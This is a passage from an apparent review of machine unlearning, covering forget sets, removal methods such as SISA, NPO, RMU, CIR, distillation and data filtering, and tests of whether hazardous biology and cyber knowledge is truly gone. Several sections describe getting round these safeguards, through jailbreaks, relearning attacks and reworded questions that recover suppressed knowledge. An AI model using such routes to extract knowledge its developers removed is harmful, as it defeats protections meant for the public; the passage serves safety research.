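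Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found a similar problem in image classifiers. They added a small white patch to 1% of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same label, so the network learned to give that label whenever it saw the patch. Retraining from scratch without 80% of the altered pictures was not enough to remove the effect. Retraining by definition removes the omitted examples perfectly, so the failure came from the incomplete forget set.

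One existing method removed the effect of the patch when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the altered pictures, so it generalized from a sample, as removing knowledge requires. But it also lowered the network's overall accuracy, and it failed completely in another test, in which the researchers swapped the labels of two similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

Text has the same problem even when the aim is only to stop a model from reciting particular passages. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* trained language models, found 50-token passages that they could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the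 share fell to about 1%, and more of the surviving passages were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched for the sources of a few surviving passages and found near-duplicates of them all.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely a single work can spread. In one training collection, parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents. Sources of the lyrics on the web include a computer program, a restaurant review and a news report about a flash mob. Some of a work's text may be older than the work itself, as when a recent song quotes a poem from 1910.

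Researchers tried to make six open models forget 50 songs and books at a time, using text they found by searching training data for matches. With one removal method, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by only about 21% for those works and by 23% to 26% for works the models were supposed to keep. When the researchers instead used the exact passages from the test, those reductions were 99.4% and 86.3%. A stronger method removed much more of the target text when using the search results, but it also suppressed most of the text that the models should have kept.

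Jha and colleagues suggest that unlearning affected other works because they share phrases and sources with the targets. The models may also have learned to avoid reciting in general. In either case, a larger or more accurate forget set did not let the developer remove the targets without affecting other works.

A forget set can cover a particular wording more easily than a fact, because the same fact can appear in sentences that share no phrases. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes adding paraphrases and logical consequences to the forget set, even if they never appeared in training. This may help a removal method generalize, but it departs from both of Triantafillou and colleagues' definitions, because a sentence that was never in the training data had no effect on the model to undo.

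### Rebuilding what was removed

A complete forget set may still not be enough, because a capable model can work out a missing fact from others. In a test from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), researchers tried to make a model forget that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. They measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model is certain. Entropy for this fact rose from 0.411 to 1.205, so the fact appeared to be gone. But the model was still more certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (0.726) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.361), which together imply the fact it was supposed to forget.

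Other inferences are only probable. The same model could guess that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, because a neighboring town is, but neighboring towns can be in different counties. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for such leaks with standard rules of logic, for example that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a goal called deep unlearning, which requires that a removed fact can't be deduced from anything the model retains. This is stricter than example removal and can be stricter than knowledge removal. A model retrained without the statement about Brookfield Place, but with the other two, might make the same inference. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it identified hidden cities from their distances to other places. An edited model could therefore match its reference model exactly and still reveal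 the removed fact.

To prevent the inference, a developer would also have to remove one of the two supporting facts. Each is harmless in itself, and logic doesn't determine which one to remove. The form of storage makes little difference here. A model that stores the two facts as separate records can still combine them if it can reason, so deleting only the record of the inferred fact wouldn't be enough, even in a pure exemplar learner.

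Barez and colleagues apply this argument to dangerous abilities. A model that has lost its knowledge of particular security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts, and one that has lost a method for making a dangerous chemical might find another. Barez and colleagues present these as risks and don't measure how often they happen. The risk should grow as models get better at reasoning, so a removal that works today may not be enough for a more capable model with the same gaps.

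### What harmless uses lose

Removal should do the least damage where a network stores something close to a separate record. According to *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), the difficulty depends partly on how much the network has memorized the forget set and how entangled that set is with the retain set, the examples whose effects should stay. In small experiments in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), networks that had memorized more lost their performance on the forget set faster. But a network that loses performance quickly doesn't necessarily match a reference model, because a method can easily push performance below the reference model's.

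Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested entanglement directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models on Wikipedia, about 3.7% of which was biology. Biology articles could change only a small group of weights set aside for them during a share of the training that ranged from none for one model to all for another. The larger this share was, the more a model's internal activity on biology differed from its activity on other subjects.

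The researchers then used three methods to remove biology from each model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the models that kept biology most separate. With the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The special training may have changed other properties of the models too. Still, the data and removal methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage.

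Performance fell more in subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than in the rest. The abstractions that a developer most wants to remove may therefore be the ones that doctors and chemists use. Barez and colleagues add that removal can also make a model less safe. A model that has lost its knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in code it writes or reviews.

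Links between facts have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) examined how strongly each fact was connected to others in a model, and reports that well-connected facts were easier to recall before removal (correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51). After a method that pushes weights away from the forget set, they were less likely than other facts to survive (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25), probably because removing each fact also changed weights shared by other facts in the set. After a method that mainly overrides the model's answers, well-connected facts were still the easiest to recall. The correlations are modest, but they suggest that shared weights can help a developer remove a group of related facts, even though they make it harder to remove one fact alone.

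### When nobody can list the examples

Removing knowledge requires a reference model, and building that model requires a list of what to leave out. A sample isn't enough to determine the list, because three photographs of robins could stand for robins, songbirds or all birds. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their definition excludes general skills such as edge detection. They also note that developers of language models often build a forget set without knowing whether any of it was in the training data.

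These limits affect many of the abilities that matter most for safety. Barez and colleagues describe cases ranging from single data points, to knowledge spread over many documents, to abilities that arise when a model combines language, reasoning and facts. Removing a description of one dangerous procedure is fairly easy to define. Removing the ability to devise such a procedure is harder to define, because the relevant examples might include much of chemistry and every text from which the model learned to plan.

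Triantafillou and colleagues defend their distinction against the objection that researchers already separate "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They argue that those terms don't specify an outcome, since a method given the same few examples might change nothing, remove only those examples or remove a whole concept. They answer a second objection, that each paper could state its own goal, by arguing that shared definitions would help researchers compare results and choose suitable tests. This answer is weaker, because clear statements in each paper would solve much of the problem. But Goel and colleagues' results do show that a method can succeed at one goal and fail at the other.

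In a June 2026 position paper, *Position*, Sangyeon Yoon, Yeachan Jun and Albert No call the term "machine unlearning" overused and propose the opposite vocabulary. They would reserve the term for removing examples and use words such as "suppression", "editing" or "alignment" for other goals. This dispute is partly about words, since both groups want researchers to name the reference model they are aiming for.

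Yoon and colleagues argue that a request to forget bomb-making has no fixed meaning until someone decides whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. That decision is a matter of policy, unlike a list of training examples, which is a matter of fact. They are right that someone has to draw the boundary, but once a developer has drawn it and can identify the examples inside it, Triantafillou and colleagues' reference model gives the request a definite meaning.

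Yoon and colleagues also show that removing examples can involve more than removing memorized details. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to remove those solutions, the model should stop reciting them and lose any skill it would not have had without them, so removing a large set of examples can mean removing an abstraction.

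One objection is that retraining a large model is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues respond by suggesting substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before training on the unwanted data. Another objection is that a retrained model may still answer the forbidden questions, because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since example removal is only meant to undo the effect of the listed examples.

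That answer works for a privacy or copyright request about particular data, but not for dangerous knowledge, where the concern is what a user can get from the model. Even removing knowledge makes a model only as safe as the reference model it is meant to match. If a model that never trained on a dangerous subject can still work out the answers from general chemistry, an edited model that matches it perfectly can too. So a developer would need to test the reference model, or the best available substitute, on the dangerous task before treating a match as a success.

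## How do removal methods work, and what does each assume about storage?

Each removal method depends on an assumption about where a network stores the unwanted material. Some methods target particular training examples, while others target the internal activity that a topic produces. More drastic methods, which rebuild the network or keep the material out during training, usually require more resources but depend less on knowing how the network stores what it learned.

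### Keeping examples apart

The surest way to remove an example is to train a new model without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made this cheaper by changing the original training. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples at random into groups called shards.
2. Train a separate network on each shard and share nothing between the networks.
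3. Feed each network its shard in slices. Train on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
4. Let the networks vote on each new case.

To remove an example, the developer finds the one network that trained on it, goes back to the last copy saved before that example's slice, and retrains from there. The other networks never saw the example, so they stay as they are.

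With S shards and R slices, the largest possible speed-up over full retraining is

S × (R + 1) ÷ 2

which is 510 for 20 shards and 50 slices. Reaching it takes a single request for an example in the last slice. On average, slicing saves only about a third of a shard's retraining, and several requests usually fall in different shards. Eight requests affect about seven of the 20 shards. The savings that Bourtoule and colleagues found with 20 shards and 50 slices were therefore much smaller:

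| Training data | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| House numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

For the ImageNet figure, an answer is correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. Starting from networks already trained on other data cut the accuracy loss to about 2 points, but SISA can't remove anything those networks learned from that data.

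SISA assumes nothing about storage. It removes examples exactly even if each network spreads every example over all its weights, because the developer knows which network trained on which example. But isolating examples this way lowers accuracy on rare cases. If a collection contains one penguin, only one of the 20 networks trains on it. With the chances used earlier for the penguin (95% for a network that trained on it and 30% for one that did not), "bird" would get only about seven of the 20 votes. SISA therefore loses much of the memorization that Feldman thinks rare cases require. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly attribute the loss of accuracy on complex tasks to the small number of examples per category in each shard.

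SISA also works poorly for removing a whole subject. If a developer distributes 400 robin photographs at random across 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain some, so removing robins means retraining all 20 networks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies SISA to whole categories of pictures, using structured subsets to confine retraining to particular parts of the model. The developer has to guess before training which subjects might need to be removed to benefit from this.

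### Running training in reverse

Most language models are single networks that have already trained on everything, so researchers often start with gradient ascent. It reverses the sign in the usual training step and applies it to the forget set:

new weight = old weight + (step size × slope)

Gradient ascent changes the weights in steps that make the model worse at predicting the forget set, the examples to be removed. It assumes that training added a separate contribution to the weights for each example, which steps in the opposite direction can subtract. But the size of each contribution depended on the weights at the time, so steps taken after training may not cancel it exactly. The formula also doesn't specify when to stop.

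Gradient ascent trains a model to forget examples by raising its loss on them. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the unwanted answer, and it has no upper limit. In a simple classifier, each step pushes the score of that answer down with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.999 when p is 0.1%, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general performance soon collapsed and it produced gibberish.

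Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), gives each example the loss

(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability of the unwanted answer before unlearning began, and β sets how soon the method eases off. The effect is to multiply each push from gradient ascent by

2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

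"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" compares gradient ascent with negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The experiments train Llama 2 7B on all the authors, use each method to make it forget some of them, and compare the result with a reference model trained without those authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the reference model after six steps and then got much worse. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors both matched the reference model and kept most of the model's general ability. The model then answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong details, much as a model that had never read about them would.

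"Matched" means only that a statistical test found no clear difference. TOFU is an easy case because the forget set contains all the training data about these authors, so removing the examples also removes the knowledge. Dangerous biology is harder to remove because the forget set contains only a sample of the relevant text, and the model can learn much of the knowledge from harmless text.

### Disrupting a subject inside the network

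*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed that harder problem. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the questions cover material that leads up to it, lies close to it or forms part of it, so that researchers can publish them without publishing the hazardous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average.

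A low score suggests a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts it knows.

Li and colleagues also introduced a removal method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Instead of changing the model's answers directly, it changes the activity in one layer. The developer picks a random direction u and a length c, then trains the model to lower two losses:

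forget loss = average squared distance between the layer's activity on hazardous text and c × u

retain loss = average squared distance between the layer's activity on harmless text and its original activity on that text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The number α sets the balance. If a layer had only two units, with activity (3, 1) on a hazardous text and a target of (6, 8), the forget loss would be 3² + 7² = 58. Training moves the activity towards the target, which is unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues found that unusually large activity in an early layer makes it hard for later layers to process the text.

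The forget set consisted of research papers and computer code on the relevant subjects, and did not include the test questions. The results were good on all three models:

| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
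| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score changed little, but its scores dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects close to the target, even though many of those questions are introductory. Its scores on college biology and computer science held steady. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training didn't teach the model to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. They didn't try to remove chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

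RMU assumes that each subject corresponds to a recognizable pattern of activity inside the network. This makes it better suited than gradient ascent to removing abstractions, because a new text on the same subject should produce similar activity even if it shares no sentences with the forget set. But RMU changes weights in only three layers, so any facts stored in other layers remain. Li and colleagues say that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

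The method also doesn't transfer easily between models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, ran RMU on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and gave each model a combined score for forgetting WMDP and keeping MMLU. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral 7B but barely changed on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3. Their own version, which adjusts the direction of activity but not its length and learns α during training, did better than RMU on three of the models and scored zero on Llama. The best α varied widely between models, so some of these failures may come from poor settings.

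Atil and colleagues also tried to remove the tendency to produce toxic language. The objective they had designed to remove knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while one that targeted a separate direction in each of several layers lowered it by 6% to 24%. The region of activity to target when removing knowledge of a subject may therefore be the wrong one for removing a tendency.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy targeted individual features related to biology in two small Gemma models. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break a model's activity into simpler features. Changing a single feature removed some of the WMDP biology answers with few side effects outside biology. Setting a feature to zero had no useful effect, so they had to make it negative. When they changed many features at once to cover more topics, the side effects were as large as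 RMU's or larger.

### Sparing what facts have in common

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) traces much of this damage to general concepts that harmful and harmless text share. Sondej and Yang calculated the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. By their measure, those changes would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the fact about Paris. Most of the many ways to make "Paris" less likely, such as making the model forget what "capital" means, damage other facts too.

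As a simplified example, suppose a layer has one unit that responds to questions about capitals, one that responds to France and one that responds to Spain. Its activity is (10, 1, 0) for the fact about France's capital and (10, 0, 1) for the fact about Spain's. Their similarity is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a weight change based on one fact will also affect the other. Removing the shared first number reduces the similarity to 0, which prevents this.

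Real concepts don't each have their own unit, so CIR looks for common directions in the activity:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activity entering each MLP layer, along with the slopes that training sends back to it.
2. Find the average of each, and the directions in which each varies most from text to text.
3. Subtract the parts of the activity and slopes that lie along the average and those directions.
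4. Multiply what is left of the activity by what is left of the slopes to get the weight changes.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 common directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They also used a loss that makes each chosen MLP layer's output on the forget set less like its original output.

They tested CIR on WMDP questions with Llama 3.1 8B, stopping once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. They then ran a relearning test, training the model a little further on other facts from the same field to measure how much of the lost performance returned. CIR still reduced accuracy on biology questions 80 times as much as the best rival method, even though they had allowed the rival to do 30 times as much damage to performance on ordinary text. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, since accuracy on four-option questions can fall only about 75 percentage points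 before it reaches chance, and the rival's reduction must therefore have been less than one point.

CIR takes one to two seconds per fact on a single processor. Writing the forget set is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Sondej and Yang tested only a few hundred facts, using short sentences with little besides the fact itself, and they expect real protection to require orders of magnitude more facts. A fact may also need sentences in several languages. The weight changes for the English sentence about Paris carried over to the German version at 54% strength, but to the Russian version at only 16% and the Portuguese version at 4%.

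In effect, CIR treats a fact as whatever remains after subtracting the abstractions it shares with other text. This protects harmless uses but limits what the method can remove. If a model works out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry and general planning skills, it is using common concepts that CIR is designed to preserve. Sondej and Yang make a similar point about tendencies such as deception, which may depend on concepts that appear throughout the training data.

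### Starting from what should stay

All these methods need a forget set, and for many dangerous abilities nobody can write a complete one. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by listing only what to keep. The model generates text, and training makes its predictions on that text as uncertain as possible, while ordinary training preserves its abilities in a chosen field, such as medicine.

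They tested the resulting models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Before unlearning, two sets of jailbreaks succeeded 52.5% and 51.1% of the time against a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Unlearning from a list of harmful examples reduced those rates to 21.0% and 22.9%, while exclusive unlearning reduced them to 0.0% and 0.3%. The model's average on medical multiple-choice tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Exclusive unlearning suits a medical assistant but not a general chatbot, because it discards harmless knowledge as well as harmful knowledge. The researchers also replaced highly uncertain outputs with a fixed refusal, so the low rates don't show what the weights contain.

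In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much those two things can differ. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the same probabilities.

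When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other two learned it slowly and at about the same rate. All three had started with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from the weights. The formerly bilingual model's weights still contained something useful for learning Korean that no longer appeared in its outputs.

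Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. The new network starts from random weights, so it can pick up only what affects the original's outputs. Lee and colleagues used this to strengthen existing removal methods. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with a method that takes little compute, such as RMU, then distilled the result into a new network. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, the new networks relearned the missing ability much more slowly than models that had gone through only the first step.

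Distillation from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

The method damages the suppressed network by shrinking its weights and adding random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. The damaged network is then trained to copy the undamaged suppressed network. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels, because the damaged network learned what to leave out by copying the suppressed one.

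Distillation works without knowing where the unwanted ability is stored, but the first step has to keep that ability out of the outputs. In the arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after RMU than after another method. RMU had left the model with 62% on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the other method. The tests also used abilities that are fairly easy to separate. A model learns little Korean from English text, but it does learn some of what it needs for dangerous biology from ordinary biology. On the WMDP questions, with the 2-billion-weight model Gemma 2, distillation again slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to a short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

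### Filtering the training data

A network can't store what isn't in its training data, so a developer can remove dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used another language model to list key terms from about 24,000 hazard-related papers. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two. They could then use a small classifier to choose which of the rest to keep.

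The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the specialized data for the final stage. Adding the classifier reduced the share dropped from the final-stage data to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents there as acceptable. The whole filtering process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

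The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP biology questions, they scored at chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

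A filtered model is close to the reference model that defines knowledge removal, and these results suggest that matching such a model would be enough for factual questions in this field, at least for models of this size. The models were trained on plenty of other biology and still couldn't reconstruct most of the missing facts. A larger model that reasons better might reconstruct them, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can devise a procedure.

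Filtering's main limit is that it can't keep out what a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Filtering had kept facts out of the weights but left the general ability to read a passage and use it, which the models had learned from the rest of their training text. A chatbot that searches the web could find such passages without the user supplying them.

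O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model would add little. This argument holds for looking up a single fact, but is weaker when the model explains difficult papers or combines several. They also see a possible benefit, since a company could give trusted researchers a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

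A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped by making the models worse at using the summaries. Like RMU, it scrambles internal activity on harmful text. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the summary.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a bad request without knowing any particular fact. If so, filtering, like removing examples, depends on someone being able to identify the documents that matter.

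### Routing knowledge into removable weights

A model learns from every dangerous document that a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the dangerous documents in the training data and controls where the network stores what it learns from them. In its method, selective gradient masking, the developer sets aside some weights before training, trains them on text labeled as dangerous, and deletes them afterwards. Memorization sinks use a similar idea for repeated passages, while selective gradient masking targets a whole subject.

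In tests with two languages and with Wikipedia's biology articles, the method balanced forgetting unwanted material and keeping the rest better than filtering did. It also tolerated wrong labels. In the language test, very little information from unlabeled text in the unwanted language reached the ordinary weights. One likely reason, as with memorization sinks, is that the reserved weights already predicted such text well. When a filter misses unwanted text, that text trains the entire network.

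Routing separates knowledge of a subject from the rest of the model during training, whereas methods like RMU rely on finding that separation in a model that is already trained. Routing uses compute less efficiently than ordinary training, and the developer has to choose the subject in advance, but one training run can produce both a full model and a restricted one.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What has to be true for it to work | Main cost | Main side effect or limit |
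|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | The developer can list the examples | Many separate networks | Less accurate on complex tasks |
| NPO | The forget set covers what the model should lose | A short training run | Poorly suited to knowledge with other sources |
| RMU | The subject has distinctive activity in one layer | A short training run | Damages neighboring subjects |
| CIR | Dangerous facts differ from common concepts | Writing text for every fact | Leaves general abilities alone |
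| Distillation | The ability no longer shows in the outputs | Most of a full retraining | General scores fall if the repair is short |
| Filtering | Someone can identify the documents | A new model, plus under 1% for the filter | Model can still use the prompt |
| Routing | Someone chooses the subject before training | Less efficient training | Hard to change the subject later |

The methods that need little compute make most sense when a company keeps the weights private, because users then can't retrain the model freely. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the original. This also makes the side effects less harmful, since the people who most need the removed knowledge can still get it. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, which strengthens the case for filtering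 or distillation.

Distillation may cost less in practice than the table suggests, because companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They could suppress a dangerous ability before distilling and so remove it more durably at little extra cost.

The leading laboratories have reason to consider these methods, because their models may have dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote several of their statements from 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that within a few months, a model might give novices serious help with causing harm. Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out such help, and as a precaution OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

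Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, also mentioned in 2025 that they filter harmful content from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Those details matter because a filter that catches only explicit instructions would leave very different knowledge in a model than one that drops a tenth of all documents.

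## How can one check that knowledge is gone and not just hidden?

If a tester can recover supposedly removed knowledge from a model, the knowledge was still there, but a failed attempt proves much less because someone else may succeed. The best evidence of removal is that the edited model answers questions and learns new material as a model that never had the knowledge would. Most methods that researchers have examined closely appear to suppress knowledge, keeping it out of the model's answers but leaving it in the weights.

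Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning alone, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The answer is 1948.) Now imagine a world in which the answer was 1949 and the training text said so. If removal works, the edited weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way:

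I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. Identifying the right one of two equally likely years takes one bit. If someone could use U(θ) to pick the right year 90% of the time, U(θ) would still hold at least 0.53 bits about the answer.

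This definition works for facts that could easily have been different, but it fits abstractions badly, because nobody can say what a network's weights would look like in a world where 60 + 70 made 131. Most practical tests also work better on lists of facts than on skills.

### Test scores

The simplest check is to ask the network questions about the subject before and after removal and compare its scores. The scores reflect any knowledge the network uses in its answers, whether that knowledge is stored as separate records or as a general pattern. They can't reveal knowledge that the network retains but doesn't express.

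Developers usually treat a fall to 25% on a four-option test as success, because guessing gives 25%. But a model that still knows the answers could also score 25% if it can no longer match them to their letters. A score far below 25% on a long test, such as 5%, is also a bad sign, because the model must have some information about which answers are right to avoid them so reliably.

Sometimes changing the questions is enough to change the result. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work that recovered supposedly forgotten information about Harry Potter from a model in several ways, one of which was changing the format of the questions. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise found that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover. Failed attempts to recover knowledge are also weak evidence that it is gone. Models treated with RMU,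 the method that scrambles internal activity on a chosen subject, resisted many automated attacks, but people working by hand still got harmful information from them.

### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. The tester might check whether the model predicts a passage unusually well, or labels an atypical picture correctly.

How well this works depends on how much the network memorized the example. Suppose a penguin photograph was in the training data of half of a large group of networks, and the tester guesses "it was in" whenever a network labels the photograph correctly. Then

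chance of a correct guess = 0.5 + (memorization score ÷ 2)

The tester is right 82.5% of the time for the penguin, whose score is 0.65, but only 50% of the time for an ordinary robin, whose score is zero. More elaborate tests also use the network's probabilities and can be more accurate, but they too need the example to have had an effect on the network that the other examples didn't produce.

Membership tests are therefore useful for checking whether examples have been removed, at least those the network memorized. They reveal little about abstractions. A network could pass the test for every robin in its training data and still recognize robins. Deeb and Roger make the same objection for dangerous knowledge, where the question is whether a fact remains in the model rather than whether a certain page was in its training data.

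Unlearning can also fail by raising the loss on the targeted text too far. Suppose a model's loss is usually about 3 on unfamiliar text and 2 on text from its training data. If gradient ascent pushes the loss on one passage up to 9, a simple test will classify the passage as unfamiliar. But unfamiliar text doesn't have a loss of 9, so anyone who sees that figure can tell that a developer tried to remove the passage.

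### Comparing answers with a reference model

The odd loss shows why testers need to know how a model behaves when it never learned the material. TOFU, the question set that researchers used to test NPO, makes this easy because its 200 authors are invented, so no model can have read about them elsewhere. It has 20 questions about each author. Testers compare the edited model with a reference model that never trained on the authors that the edited model is supposed to forget.

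TOFU's forget quality measures how closely the two models' answers agree. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates a truth ratio, with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the right answer 0.4, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. A model that was never trained on text about the author should give all the answers about the same probability, so its ratios should be closer to 1.

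The tester then compares the edited model's ratios with the reference model's, using a standard statistical test called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below a cutoff, and finds the largest gap across all cutoffs. If 60% of one model's ratios are below 0.8 but only 40% of the other's are, the gap at that cutoff is 0.2. Forget quality is the chance of getting a largest gap at least as big as the one observed if the models did not differ. Researchers usually count a forget quality above 0.05 as a pass.

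A test with fewer questions is therefore easier to pass. The test for forgetting 1% of the authors has 40 questions, and a gap of 0.2 then gives a forget quality of about 0.40, which passes comfortably. The test for forgetting 10% has 400 questions, and the same gap gives about 0.0000002, which fails. A pass on a small forget set may mean only that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

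Forget quality improves on a simple score because it penalizes a model for showing too little knowledge as well as too much. But it still depends on outputs. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gave almost the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean, yet it then learned Korean much faster, which comparing their outputs beforehand would not have predicted.

### Savings

Psychologists have long used relearning to find memories that people can't recall. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described experiments in which he memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn them again. He expressed the benefit as savings:

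savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus still saved about a third of the work after a day and about a fifth after a month. Someone who can't recite a single syllable of a list may still show savings, so a recall test can miss a memory that relearning reveals.

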